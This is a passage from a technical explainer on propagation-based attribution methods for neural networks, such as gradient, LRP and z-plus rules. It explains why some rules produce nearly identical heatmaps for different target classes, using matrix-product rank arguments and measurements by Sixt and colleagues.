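# Task Sensitivity of Propagation-Based Attribution Methods in Neural Networks

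## How a prediction is propagated back to the input

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a neural network by scoring how much each input feature mattered to the output. The features are pixels in an image and tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. The array of scores is called an attribution map, and software usually displays it as a heatmap. Propagation-based methods compute the whole map in a backward pass, which starts with a number at the network's output and propagates it back through the layers to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for deep image classifiers with the ordinary gradient. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, replaced the gradient with their own rules. Their method, layer-wise relevance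 propagation (LRP), assigns each neuron a quantity called relevance and distributes it among the neurons that feed into it. Methods that replace the gradient's rule with another are called modified backpropagation methods.

These methods are in current use. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) adopted LRP as its main tool after LRP scored highest in a comparison of faithfulness, which is how closely a map reflects what the network's output depends on. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses LRP to study why language models fail on benchmark questions.

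A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, and a user can ask for a map of any class, called the target class. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should pick out the cat and the map for "dog" should pick out the dog. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju and colleagues tested this with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" were indistinguishable, and both showed both animals. In a longer paper with the same short title, *Grad-CAM* (2016), they showed people such maps and asked which class each one explained. People named the right class in 44.44% of cases with guided backpropagation, and in 61.23% when the researchers combined it with a coarser, class-specific heatmap.

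In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found the same behaviour in one of the LRP rules. Using VGG-16, a standard image classifier, they computed maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same picture. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them added up to 0.000371. They suggest that few people had noticed because the usual benchmark images show one object each, and a map that highlights the only object looks right whatever class it is supposed to explain.

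Two classes can correctly have similar maps. If the network relies on the same patch of fur for both "tabby" and "tiger cat", their maps should look alike. Similar maps are much harder to justify for a cat and a dog on opposite sides of the image.

### The backward pass as a product of matrices

A ReLU network alternates two operations. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of learned weights, then rectifies the result, which means replacing every negative number with zero. Sixt and colleagues fold the bias terms into the weight matrices, and with that convention a network of $n$ layers is

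$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_l = [W_l h_{l-1}]^+ \ \text{ for } l = 1, \dots, n-1, \qquad f(x) = W_n h_{n-1}.$$

Here $x$ is the image written as a list of pixel values, $[\cdot]^+$ is the rectification, and $f(x)$ is the list of logits. Convolutional layers fit the same formula because a convolution is multiplication by a matrix in which many entries repeat or equal zero.

The softmax turns logits into probabilities, and most attribution methods start from the logits. Simonyan and colleagues also used the logit in a related problem, searching for an image that maximises one class's score. They avoided the probability because a search can raise it by lowering the other classes' scores. Similarly, an attribution map for the probability of "cat" mixes in evidence about "dog".

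How much would the logit of class $k$ change if one pixel changed slightly? The chain rule gives the answer for all pixels at once:

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^\top M_1 \, W_2^\top M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^\top M_{n-1} \, W_n^\top v .$$

The product is evaluated from right to left. The vector $v$ has a 1 in the position of the target class and 0 everywhere else, so $W_n^\top v$ contains the weights that feed logit $k$. Each $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that was active on this image and a 0 for every neuron that the rectification set to zero. Each further pair of factors takes the vector back one layer. Residual networks, which add a block's input to its output, contribute factors of the form $I + G$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$ is the derivative of the block.

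If we ask about "dog" instead of "cat" for the same image, the activations stay the same, so every matrix in the product does too, and only $v$ changes. Let $C$ be the product of the lower layers' matrices, and let $u_{\text{cat}}$ and $u_{\text{dog}}$ be the vectors that come down from the upper layers (those nearest the output). The two maps are $C u_{\text{cat}}$ and $C u_{\text{dog}}$, which differ only if the two vectors differ and $C$ preserves the difference down to the pixels.

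The upper layers turn general features, such as edges and fur, into a decision between classes. Only these layers and $v$ make the computation depend on the question. If their influence is lost before propagation reaches the input, the user gets nearly the same map whatever the question was.

Modified backpropagation mostly keeps this layout. An LRP rule replaces $W_l^\top M_l$ with a matrix $Z_l$, which depends on the weights and on the activations for this image, but not on the target class. (Guided backpropagation rectifies the backward signal as well, so its backward pass is no longer a plain matrix product.)

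### Four rules, and one neuron worked by hand

**The gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which a class score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the class score. Their map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel or, for colour images, the largest absolute value among the colour channels. Such maps tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

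A more basic limitation is that the gradient measures how the score reacts to small changes in the input, which can be a poor guide to how the score came about. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

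**Gradient times input.** This method multiplies each entry of the gradient by the input value at the same position:

$$R = x \odot \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues compare it to how people who work with linear models often multiply each coefficient by its feature value to see what drove a prediction.

**LRP-z**, the basic LRP rule. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_{ij}$ the weight on its connection to neuron $j$ one layer up. The product $a_i w_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributes to neuron $j$. The pass starts with relevance $f_k(x)$ at the target logit and zero at all others. Each neuron then divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

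$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} \, R_j .$$

**The z-plus rule.** This rule does the same with the positive contributions alone. With $w_{ij}^+$ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} \, R_j .$$

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived the formula from a theory of how to decompose a network's output. They also point out that when a layer's inputs are positive, as they are after a rectification, the formula is the same as LRP-α1β0, a rule already in the LRP family.

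For a single layer, take an output neuron with two inputs. Their activations are 2 and 1 and their weights are 3 and −2. The first input contributes +6, the second contributes −2, and the neuron's value is 4. With no bias, and with 4 as the relevance to share out, the rules give:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −2 | 4 |
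| LRP-z | 6/4 × 4 = 6 | −2/4 × 4 = −2 | 4 |
| z-plus | 6/6 × 4 = 4 | 0 | 4 |

Gradient times input and LRP-z also agree for whole networks. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP is equivalent to backpropagation with each nonlinearity's derivative replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a rectifier, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. Sixt and colleagues therefore count LRP-z among the gradient methods.

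LRP-z produces very large shares when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. If the second input had contributed −5.9, the neuron's value would be 0.1 and the two shares would be 60 and −59. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator. The problem is less serious than it looks in a network made only of rectifiers, because under LRP-z a neuron with a tiny activation also receives a tiny relevance, which offsets the large shares.

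The z-plus rule avoids this problem because its denominator sums only positive terms. Its drawback is that it doesn't distinguish an input that lowers the neuron's value from one with no connection to the neuron. In the last row of the table, the second input gets a score of zero even though it lowered the neuron's value by 2. In matrix form, every entry of $Z_l^+$ is zero or positive, while $W_l^\top$ and the LRP-z matrix have entries of both signs.

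### Conservation, and what display does to it

The sums in the table illustrate the principle that Bach and colleagues built LRP on. Relevance is conserved: the scores in each layer add up to the same total as in the layer above, so the pixel scores add up to the logit,

$$f_k(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p .$$

In practice, some relevance does not reach the inputs. If the neuron above had a bias of 1, its value would be 5. Under LRP-z, the inputs would still receive 6 and −2, and the bias would absorb the remaining 1. The constant ε also absorbs a little. *Playing the network backward* (2026) states that relevance is conserved except for what biases and stabilisers absorb.

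Conservation is only a weak guarantee that the map explains the logit. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that a decomposition that satisfies it is not unique and may not be meaningful. Montavon and colleagues give the example of dividing the logit evenly among all $d$ pixels, so that each gets $f_k(x)/d$. The scores sum to the logit, and none is negative as long as the logit is not. For the photograph of the cat and the dog, this produces a uniform grey map under either question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that some LRP rules can assign relevance to a feature even if the output does not depend on it.

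Montavon and colleagues also want maps to be positive, with no score below zero. They acknowledge that this assumes no pixel counts as evidence against the class. That assumption is doubtful for a picture that contains a cat and a dog, because the dog's pixels may well lower the cat's logit.

Before displaying a heatmap, Bach and colleagues divide it by its largest absolute value, which puts all scores between −1 and 1. Most later work does something similar. The colours then show the scores' proportions but not their total, which is the one quantity that conservation determines.

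The z-plus rule can make the attributions for two classes identical after rescaling. Suppose the hand-worked neuron is the logit for "cat", and a second logit, for "dog", takes the same two inputs with weights 3 and −5. The contributions to "dog" are +6 and −5, so its logit is 1. The z-plus rule gives (4, 0) for "cat" and (1, 0) for "dog", which both rescale to (1, 0). LRP-z gives (6, −2) and (6, −5), which rescale to about (1, −0.33) and (1, −0.83), so the two classes can still be told apart. The z-plus attributions coincide here only because the two classes share their positive evidence. In a deep network, the backward pass can make them coincide for classes that share much less.

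### Three senses of "depends on the task"

An attribution method is task-sensitive if its map changes when the task does. Researchers have tested this by changing three things, each of which affects a different part of the matrix product.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Part of the product affected |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Image, weights, all activations | The vector $v$ |
| Upper layers' weights | Image, lower layers and their activations | The upper matrices |
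| Labels used in training | Test image, architecture | Potentially every matrix |

Class sensitivity is sensitivity to the target class alone, with the network held fixed. The other two kinds of change come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). In their weight randomisation test, they replaced trained weights with random ones, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In their label randomisation test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared that network's maps with those of a network that had learned the true labels.

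A map can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a method starts its backward pass from the sum of all logits, so that $v$ is a vector of ones, randomizing the last layer's weights will change its map, but the map will be the same for "cat" and "dog". Conversely, a program that ignores the network and lays a different fixed stencil over the image for each class produces maps that depend on the class but not on the weights. A less extreme version of the second case occurs in practice. In an untrained network, different random weights feed each logit, so the gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" differ even though the network has learned nothing about either animal. A difference between classes therefore shows that the map depends on $v$, but not that it reflects anything the network has learned.

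The label test is harder to interpret because retraining alters the lower layers as well as the upper ones. A map that depends only on the lower layers can change under new labels even though it doesn't depend on the layers that make the decision. Guided backpropagation comes close to this pattern in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. After training on shuffled labels, its maps of handwritten digits changed visibly, though they still covered most of the digit. Randomizing the weights in the upper layers of an image classifier left the maps unchanged. Conversely, networks trained on true and shuffled labels may learn similar edge detectors, so a map that changes when weights are randomized could still look much the same for both networks.

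### Measuring whether two maps are alike

All these tests require judging whether two maps are the same, and visual inspection is unreliable for this. Adebayo and colleagues ran a plain edge detector, which uses no network, and got images strikingly similar to some attribution maps. Most studies therefore report one or both of two similarity measures.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in two images, window by window. It equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones.

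Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores in two maps, not on their size. It replaces each score with its rank in its map. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) gives the formula as the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for no relation.

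The signed version ranks the scores from the strongest evidence against the class to the strongest evidence for it. The unsigned version takes absolute values first, so it measures only whether the two maps emphasize the same pixels. If the two maps differ only in that every sign is flipped, the signed correlation is −1 and the unsigned correlation is 1.

To check the scale of the similarity measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. SSIM and both versions of the rank correlation were within 0.0005 of zero.

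Whether attributions are compared with or without their signs can change the result of a test. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the image classifier Inception v3 from the top layer down, the signed correlation for gradient times input fell to zero almost at once. The unsigned correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the test image was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. This is largely because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which keeps the image in the map even when the gradient is noise.

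## Why products of non-negative matrices lose rank

The maps for "cat" and "dog" on one photograph are $C u_{\text{cat}}$ and $C u_{\text{dog}}$, where $C$ is the product of the lower layers' matrices and the two vectors come from the upper layers. If $C$ has rank 1, it sends every vector to a multiple of one fixed vector $c$, so both maps look the same after rescaling. The individual layers of a trained network are far from rank 1. However, their matrices have no negative entries under the z-plus rule, and a long product of such matrices comes close to rank 1 under fairly mild conditions.

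### The theorem and its conditions

Sixt and colleagues prove this for an infinite sequence of matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$, with $A_1$ nearest the input. They assume that:

- every entry of every matrix is zero or positive;
- the matrices approach a limit as the sequence goes on;
- the limit has no zero column and no two columns that are orthogonal to each other.

Up to an overall scale, the product then approaches a rank-1 matrix,

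$$A_1 A_2 \cdots A_n \;\longrightarrow\; c\,\gamma^\top ,$$

in which column $j$ is the vector $c$ multiplied by the number $\gamma_j$. The full proof adds two technical assumptions: the sizes of the matrices stay bounded, and no matrix in the sequence has a zero column.

Most of the mathematics is older. According to *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* (1979), the statistician John Hajnal had already shown that products of square non-negative matrices approach rank 1 under broad conditions, even if the factors all differ. The 1979 paper adds that, for suitable sets of matrices, the difference in direction between any two positive vectors multiplied by the product decays at least exponentially with the number of factors. One important condition is that every product of some fixed number $g$ of these matrices has only positive entries. In a network, this would mean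 that positive contributions connect every neuron to every neuron $g$ layers below. Sixt and colleagues also credit Shmuel Friedland, who studied the problem in *Convergence of products of matrices in projective spaces* (2006).

The idea of the proof is geometric. Let $P_k = A_1 \cdots A_k$ be the product of the lowest $k$ layers. Its columns span a cone, which contains every map that these layers can produce from non-negative relevance. Adding one more layer gives $P_{k+1} = P_k A_{k+1}$, and each column of $P_{k+1}$ is a sum of the columns of $P_k$ weighted by entries of $A_{k+1}$. These weights are non-negative, so each sum stays in the cone, and the new cone lies inside the old one. Each further layer can therefore narrow the range of possible maps but never widen it. If some weights were negative, a sum could point outside the cone and this argument would fail.

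The cone never grows, but without the remaining conditions it could stay the same size. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row is positive in both. In a network, orthogonal columns mean that two neurons receive positive contributions from entirely different inputs. The identity matrix is the extreme case. It is non-negative, but multiplying by it any number of times changes nothing. A network with separate streams of neurons for cats and dogs would behave in the same way, because relevance could never cross from one stream to the other.

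The condition on the limit excludes cases where the mixing fades to zero. For example, the difference between two relevance vectors might shrink by a half in the first layer, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. Every layer mixes a little, but the matrices approach the identity, and about 29% of the original difference remains however many layers follow.

A real network has finitely many layers, so its matrix product has no limit to check. The practical question is how much the cone shrinks over ten or twenty layers.

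### Two matrices that conserve relevance

Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons. Both inputs have activation 1. They feed the first neuron with weights 7 and 3, and the second with weights 4 and 6. The z-plus rule then gives the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column shows how one neuron divides its relevance, and each sums to 1, so the layer conserves relevance. Both neurons have the value 10. A second layer with the same weights therefore produces the same matrix, and so does every layer after it. Start with relevance $(1, 0)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "dog":

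| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" | Difference in first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

Every layer multiplies the difference between the two vectors by 0.3. The angle between them, which is the width of the cone, falls from 90° to 33° after one layer, 10° after two and 3° after three. Both vectors approach $(4/7, 3/7)$, which $A$ leaves unchanged. After five layers, when each map is divided by its largest score, the second pixel is 0.747 in one map and 0.754 in the other, a difference of about two grey levels out of 256.

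Now change the weights to 1 and 1 for the first neuron, and to 3 and −1 for the second. Both neurons have the value 2, and the layer can again repeat. LRP-z gives

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These columns also sum to 1, so $S$ conserves relevance just as $A$ does. But $S^2$ is the identity matrix. One layer turns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1.5, -0.5)$, and the next turns them back. The difference between the classes changes sign at every layer but stays the same size.

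The z-plus rule, applied to the same network, ignores the weight of −1, so the columns become $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, 0)$. The difference between the two vectors now halves at each layer, and after five layers they are about $(0.656, 0.344)$ and $(0.688, 0.313)$. We changed only the treatment of one negative contribution and kept the network, the image and the total relevance the same.

If a layer's matrix is two-by-two, with columns that sum to 1 and top row $(a, b)$, the layer multiplies the difference between the classes by $a - b$. Without negative entries, $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so the difference cannot grow. It keeps its full size only if the columns are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in some order, which is the orthogonal case that the theorem excludes. If negative entries are allowed, $a - b$ can take any value.

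Conservation therefore does not keep the explanations for different classes distinct, because it fixes only the sum of the scores, and the classes differ in how that sum is distributed. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also defines a conserving method as one whose matrices have columns that sum to 1, and notes that these matrices generalise the stochastic matrices of probability theory because they may contain negative values.

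Negative entries make it possible to preserve information about the question, but they don't guarantee it. A matrix with top row $(1.2, 1.1)$ and bottom row $(-0.2, -0.1)$ conserves relevance and has mixed signs, yet it shrinks the difference tenfold per layer. LRP-z also loses this information if all the weights are positive, as they are in the network behind $A$, where LRP-z and z-plus coincide.

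### Relevance as a random walk

Non-negative columns that sum to 1 are probability distributions, so one can read the z-plus rule as a random walk from the output to the input. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) built a method on this reading in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The walk starts at an output neuron and moves down one layer at each step. It picks the next neuron with probability proportional to that neuron's activation times the connecting weight, and never follows a negative weight. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk passes through it. These probabilities for each step equal the shares in the z-plus rule, so the methods differ only in whether the backward pass starts with 1 or with the logit.

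*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) supports this interpretation. It shows that z-plus relevance is the only conserving flow through the network with zero relative entropy to such a backward walk, so the two are the same probability distribution over paths. The basic LRP rule can give steps negative weights, which cannot be probabilities, so Gibaru and Nyiri had to extend relative entropy to signed quantities to include it.

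The walk makes it easier to see how the starting class loses its influence. In the network behind $A$, a walk from "cat" steps to the two neurons below with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a walk from "dog" with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. These distributions overlap by 0.4 on the first neuron and 0.3 on the second, so the two walks can be drawn jointly, without changing the probabilities of either, to land on the same neuron with probability 0.7. The next step depends only on the current neuron, not on how the walk got there. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) calls this the backward Markov property and treats it as the basic justification for propagating relevance layer by layer. Because of this property, walks that have met can stay together all the way to the input. The probability that they are still apart after five layers is at most $0.3^5$, or 0.0024, which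 is the difference in the last row of the table.

This argument works for a finite number of layers, for layers of different widths and for matrices that do not converge. If every pair of neurons in a layer overlaps by at least $\omega$, the layer multiplies the difference between two relevance distributions by at most $1-\omega$. If the same minimum overlap holds in every layer, the difference shrinks at least exponentially with depth.

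Non-negativity alone does not guarantee exponential convergence. Consider the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose columns do not both sum to 1. It meets every condition of the theorem, but the columns of its $n$-th power are $(1, 0)$ and $(n, 1)$, and the angle between them shrinks only like $1/n$. In *Almost Sure Convergence of Products of 2×2 Nonnegative Matrices*, Thomas (2013) found that the columns of a random product converge exponentially if and only if the product's two Lyapunov exponents, its long-run growth rates, differ, provided that at least one of the possible factors is not diagonal. Such slow convergence seems to be unusual. When Sixt and colleagues simulated products of random non-negative matrices, the convergence was exponential.

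### The last free number

Suppose the lower layers have reached rank 1, so that $C = c\gamma^\top$. Whatever vector $u$ comes down from above, the map is

$$C u = c\,(\gamma^\top u) = \lambda c .$$

The target class and the weights of the upper layers can influence only the single number $\lambda$. Under the z-plus rule, all columns of $C$ sum to 1 and point in the same direction, so they are identical. If $c$ also sums to 1, $\lambda$ is the total relevance, which equals the logit when there are no biases. The user already knows the logit before computing the map, so $\lambda$ adds no information. The usual rescaling for display removes $\lambda$, so the maps for two target classes look identical.

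The direction $c$ still depends on the image and on the lower layers. The walk is more likely to pass through neurons with high activations, so $c$ tends to highlight whatever strongly activates the early layers, such as the edges of an animal against a plain background.

In a network of ordinary depth, the matrix product $C$ is only approximately rank-1, so the attribution still depends slightly on which output is being explained. The strength of this dependence varies considerably with the architecture.

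### Convolution and pooling

The argument applies most directly to fully connected layers, where any two neurons are likely to share many positive inputs. It applies less directly to convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch.

Sixt and colleagues begin with the 1×1 convolution, which combines the channels at each location of the image separately. A channel is the grid of activations that one learned filter produces. Relevance stays at the same location as it passes through such a layer. Two neurons at different locations share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal and the theorem fails for the layer as a whole. It can still hold at each location, where the mix of channels converges to a fixed direction, but the amount of relevance at each location can still vary. If the cat is on the left and the dog is on the right, a stack of 1×1 convolutions could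 lose all information about which channels mattered for "cat" and still put the relevance on the left.

Larger kernels overlap, so relevance spreads between locations, but Sixt and colleagues expect slower convergence than in a fully connected layer. A 3×3 convolution moves the random walk by at most one position in each direction, so two walks that start $d$ positions apart cannot meet in fewer than $d/2$ layers. Walks from opposite corners would need at least 112 such layers on a 224×224-pixel image and at least three on a 7×7 grid.

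Image classifiers use smaller grids in deeper layers, and the last convolutional layers often have only 7×7 locations. Sixt and colleagues name these small feature maps as one reason for fast convergence in practice. Another reason is global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its average over all locations just before the classification layer. Because of this averaging, the choice of target class can change how channels are weighted but can't directly select a location. Walks from "cat" and "dog" spread over the whole grid as soon as they pass the pooling layer, so they overlap without first having to drift towards each other.

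Much of the mixing can therefore happen in the upper part of the network, before relevance reaches the large grids near the input. If two walks have not met by then, they are unlikely to meet in the lower layers. Skip connections also slow the mixing, because they send part of each neuron's relevance straight down to the same position below the block.

### Long products of signed matrices

The gradient and LRP-z use matrices with entries of both signs, so the cone argument does not apply to them, but their products can still lose rank as depth grows. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) studies a model of the gradient's matrix product at initialisation, with square layers of random Gaussian weights and random on–off gates in place of the rectifiers. The singular values of this product measure how strongly it stretches vectors along its principal directions.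 As the number of layers grows, the ratio of the second singular value to the first goes to zero, so one direction dominates in the limit, as it does for non-negative matrices.

The speed is very different. With all gates open, the formula Haas and colleagues derive implies that each layer of width $n$ multiplies this ratio by about $e^{-1/(2n)}$, apart from a correction that does not grow with depth. For a width of 128, this factor is 0.996, so twenty layers reduce the ratio by about 8%, and reducing it to 1% of its initial value would take about 1,200 layers. Closing half the gates roughly doubles the rate of decline.

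Setting the negative weights in the same Gaussian matrices to zero gives the entries a positive mean. Over $n$ inputs, the mean adds up in proportion to $n$, while the random differences between neurons grow only like $\sqrt{n}$. The corresponding factor is about $1.46/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.13 per layer at a width of 128. Greater width therefore speeds up the loss of rank for non-negative matrices but slows it down for signed ones.

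Training also changes how much rank the product loses, by an amount that these formulas do not predict. When Haas and colleagues trained a ten-layer version of their model on handwritten digits, the singular values of its partial products split into two clusters, which they interpreted as a sign that the product was effectively low-rank. A low-rank product can still have rank above 1, and one that keeps ten strong directions could still separate ten classes. Even a signed product of exactly rank 1 would retain slightly more information about which class is being explained than a non-negative one, because $\lambda$ could be positive for one class and negative for another. The two maps would then be negatives of each other, and taking absolute values would make them identical.

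Sixt and colleagues state that the gradient's matrix product does not converge to rank 1. They give no proof, but support the claim by measuring how closely random relevance vectors align in trained networks. Convergence under the z-plus rule has been proved, with an explicit rate where neurons overlap enough. The evidence on the gradient covers only particular networks at the depths in use, and the gradient of a much deeper network could also stop depending on the question.

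## Which propagation rules lose rank and which keep it

The rank-1 theorem covers only infinite products of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the loss of rank in trained networks of ordinary depth, including under rules whose matrices can have negative entries, using a metric they call cosine similarity convergence (CSC).

### Measuring alignment with random vectors

The procedure for one image is short:

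1. Choose a late layer, such as the output, and draw two random relevance vectors for it, with every entry from a standard normal distribution.
2. Propagate both vectors towards the input with the rule under test, keeping the image, the weights and the activations fixed.
3. At each layer, record the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $r^\top r' / (\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert r'\rVert)$.

Two random vectors over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, are almost perpendicular, so the cosine starts near 0. If the layers in between multiply to a rank-1 matrix, both vectors arrive as multiples of one direction and the cosine is 1. (It is −1 if the two multiples have opposite signs, which indicates the same loss.)

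A more direct measure would be the ratio of the two largest singular values of the matrix product, which grows without limit as the product approaches rank 1, but computing it requires the matrix itself. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 224 × 224 × 64 neurons, about 3.2 million, so with 1,000 classes the matrix from the logits down to that layer has about 3.2 billion entries for every image. Filling it in takes 1,000 backward passes, one per class, before the singular values can be computed. CSC needs two passes per comparison and stores only vectors.

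In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues compute a separate cosine at each location and report the median, so the test does not detect differences in how much relevance each location receives. The values at the input are also hard to interpret, because a pixel has only three colour channels. In three dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so large values are common by chance.

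Sixt and colleagues used three networks. VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections, were trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The third, a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. For each network, they took 200 validation images and five random vectors per image, giving 1,000 paths.

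LRP-z and DeepLIFT did not converge. The other modified rules reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although one setting of LRP-αβ converged less strongly on VGG-16. With the z-plus rule, the median cosine similarity exceeded $1 - 10^{-6}$ even on the six-layer network.

At the cosine threshold of 0.99, the vectors are still 8° apart, and the component of one vector perpendicular to the other has 14% of that vector's length, which could be visible in a map. At the threshold of $1 - 10^{-6}$, the angle is 0.08° and the perpendicular component is 0.14%, which nobody would see.

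Sixt and colleagues also compared finished maps, which covers what the location-by-location cosine misses. They measured the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a randomly chosen class. It was very close to 1 for the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

The theorem predicts convergence for the z-plus rule, and the measurement shows that a few layers are enough. The same holds for excitation backprop, which uses the same matrices, and for Deep Taylor Decomposition, whose special rules for the input layer also produce only non-negative values. Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation. Most of the other rules have no such proof, so the evidence for them is the measurement and some partial arguments.

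### LRP-αβ: subtracting a negative part

Bach and colleagues' LRP-αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and subtracts one from the other:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

The superscripts mark the positive and negative contributions, and both fractions are non-negative. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule. In the earlier example of a neuron with contributions +6 and −2 and relevance 4, the inputs receive 8 and −4 under the common choice $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, and 20 and −16 under $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$. The second input would still receive −16 if its contribution were −0.01, because it is the only negative one. LRP-z, by contrast, scales negative relevance with the strength of the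 inhibition.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, the rule converged even though the matrices now contain negative entries. With $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$, it still converged considerably on ResNet-50 but less on VGG-16, where the maps were noisier.

A rough calculation suggests why $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have to be so large. With random Gaussian weights and equal activations, each layer multiplies the difference between two relevance vectors by $1.46/\sqrt{n}$ under the z-plus rule, $3.8/\sqrt{n}$ for $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, and $11.3/\sqrt{n}$ for $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$. For $n = 128$ inputs per neuron, the usual setting of $\alpha = 2$ gives a factor of 0.34, which only slows the convergence, and the extreme setting of $\alpha = 5$ gives 1.0, which just about stops it. Trained networks are not random, and in a wider layer even the extreme setting would converge, so this explains the pattern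 but not the exact results. Sixt and colleagues found similar behaviour when they simulated products of random matrices and scaled up the negative entries by a factor $\beta$. The products still converged for $\beta$ below 4.

The noise has a related cause. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the total absolute relevance can grow by up to a factor of $\alpha + \beta$ at each layer, while the signed total stays equal to the logit. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image classifier, setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ inflated the absolute total to 21 times the logit in the median image. The scores in such a map are mostly large positive and negative values that cancel.

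In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) propagated positive and negative relevance separately through VGG-16 and found that both landed on the same parts of the object. A strongly active neuron takes the largest share of whatever passes through the layer, whether its weight is positive or negative. Combining the positive and negative relevance cancelled much of it and left a scatter of positive and negative scores next to each other.

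Their own method ranks neurons by the absolute size of their contributions, then subtracts the same amount from every active neuron, which makes the scores of weak neurons negative. This produces clean maps with the object in red and the background in blue, but the negative scores mark inputs that matter little, not evidence against the class. The first step also takes absolute values just below the output, so two classes that rely on the same neurons with opposite weights start from the same pattern. Sixt and colleagues did not test this method, and its layer matrices have entries of both signs, so neither the CSC results nor the theorem shows whether it loses rank.

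### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

PatternNet starts from the idea that a layer's input $h$ is a mixture of signal and noise. A weight vector has to cancel the noise as well as detect the signal, so it does not necessarily point in the direction of the signal. PatternNet estimates that direction from data. For neuron $i$ with weights $w_i$, the estimate, or pattern, is

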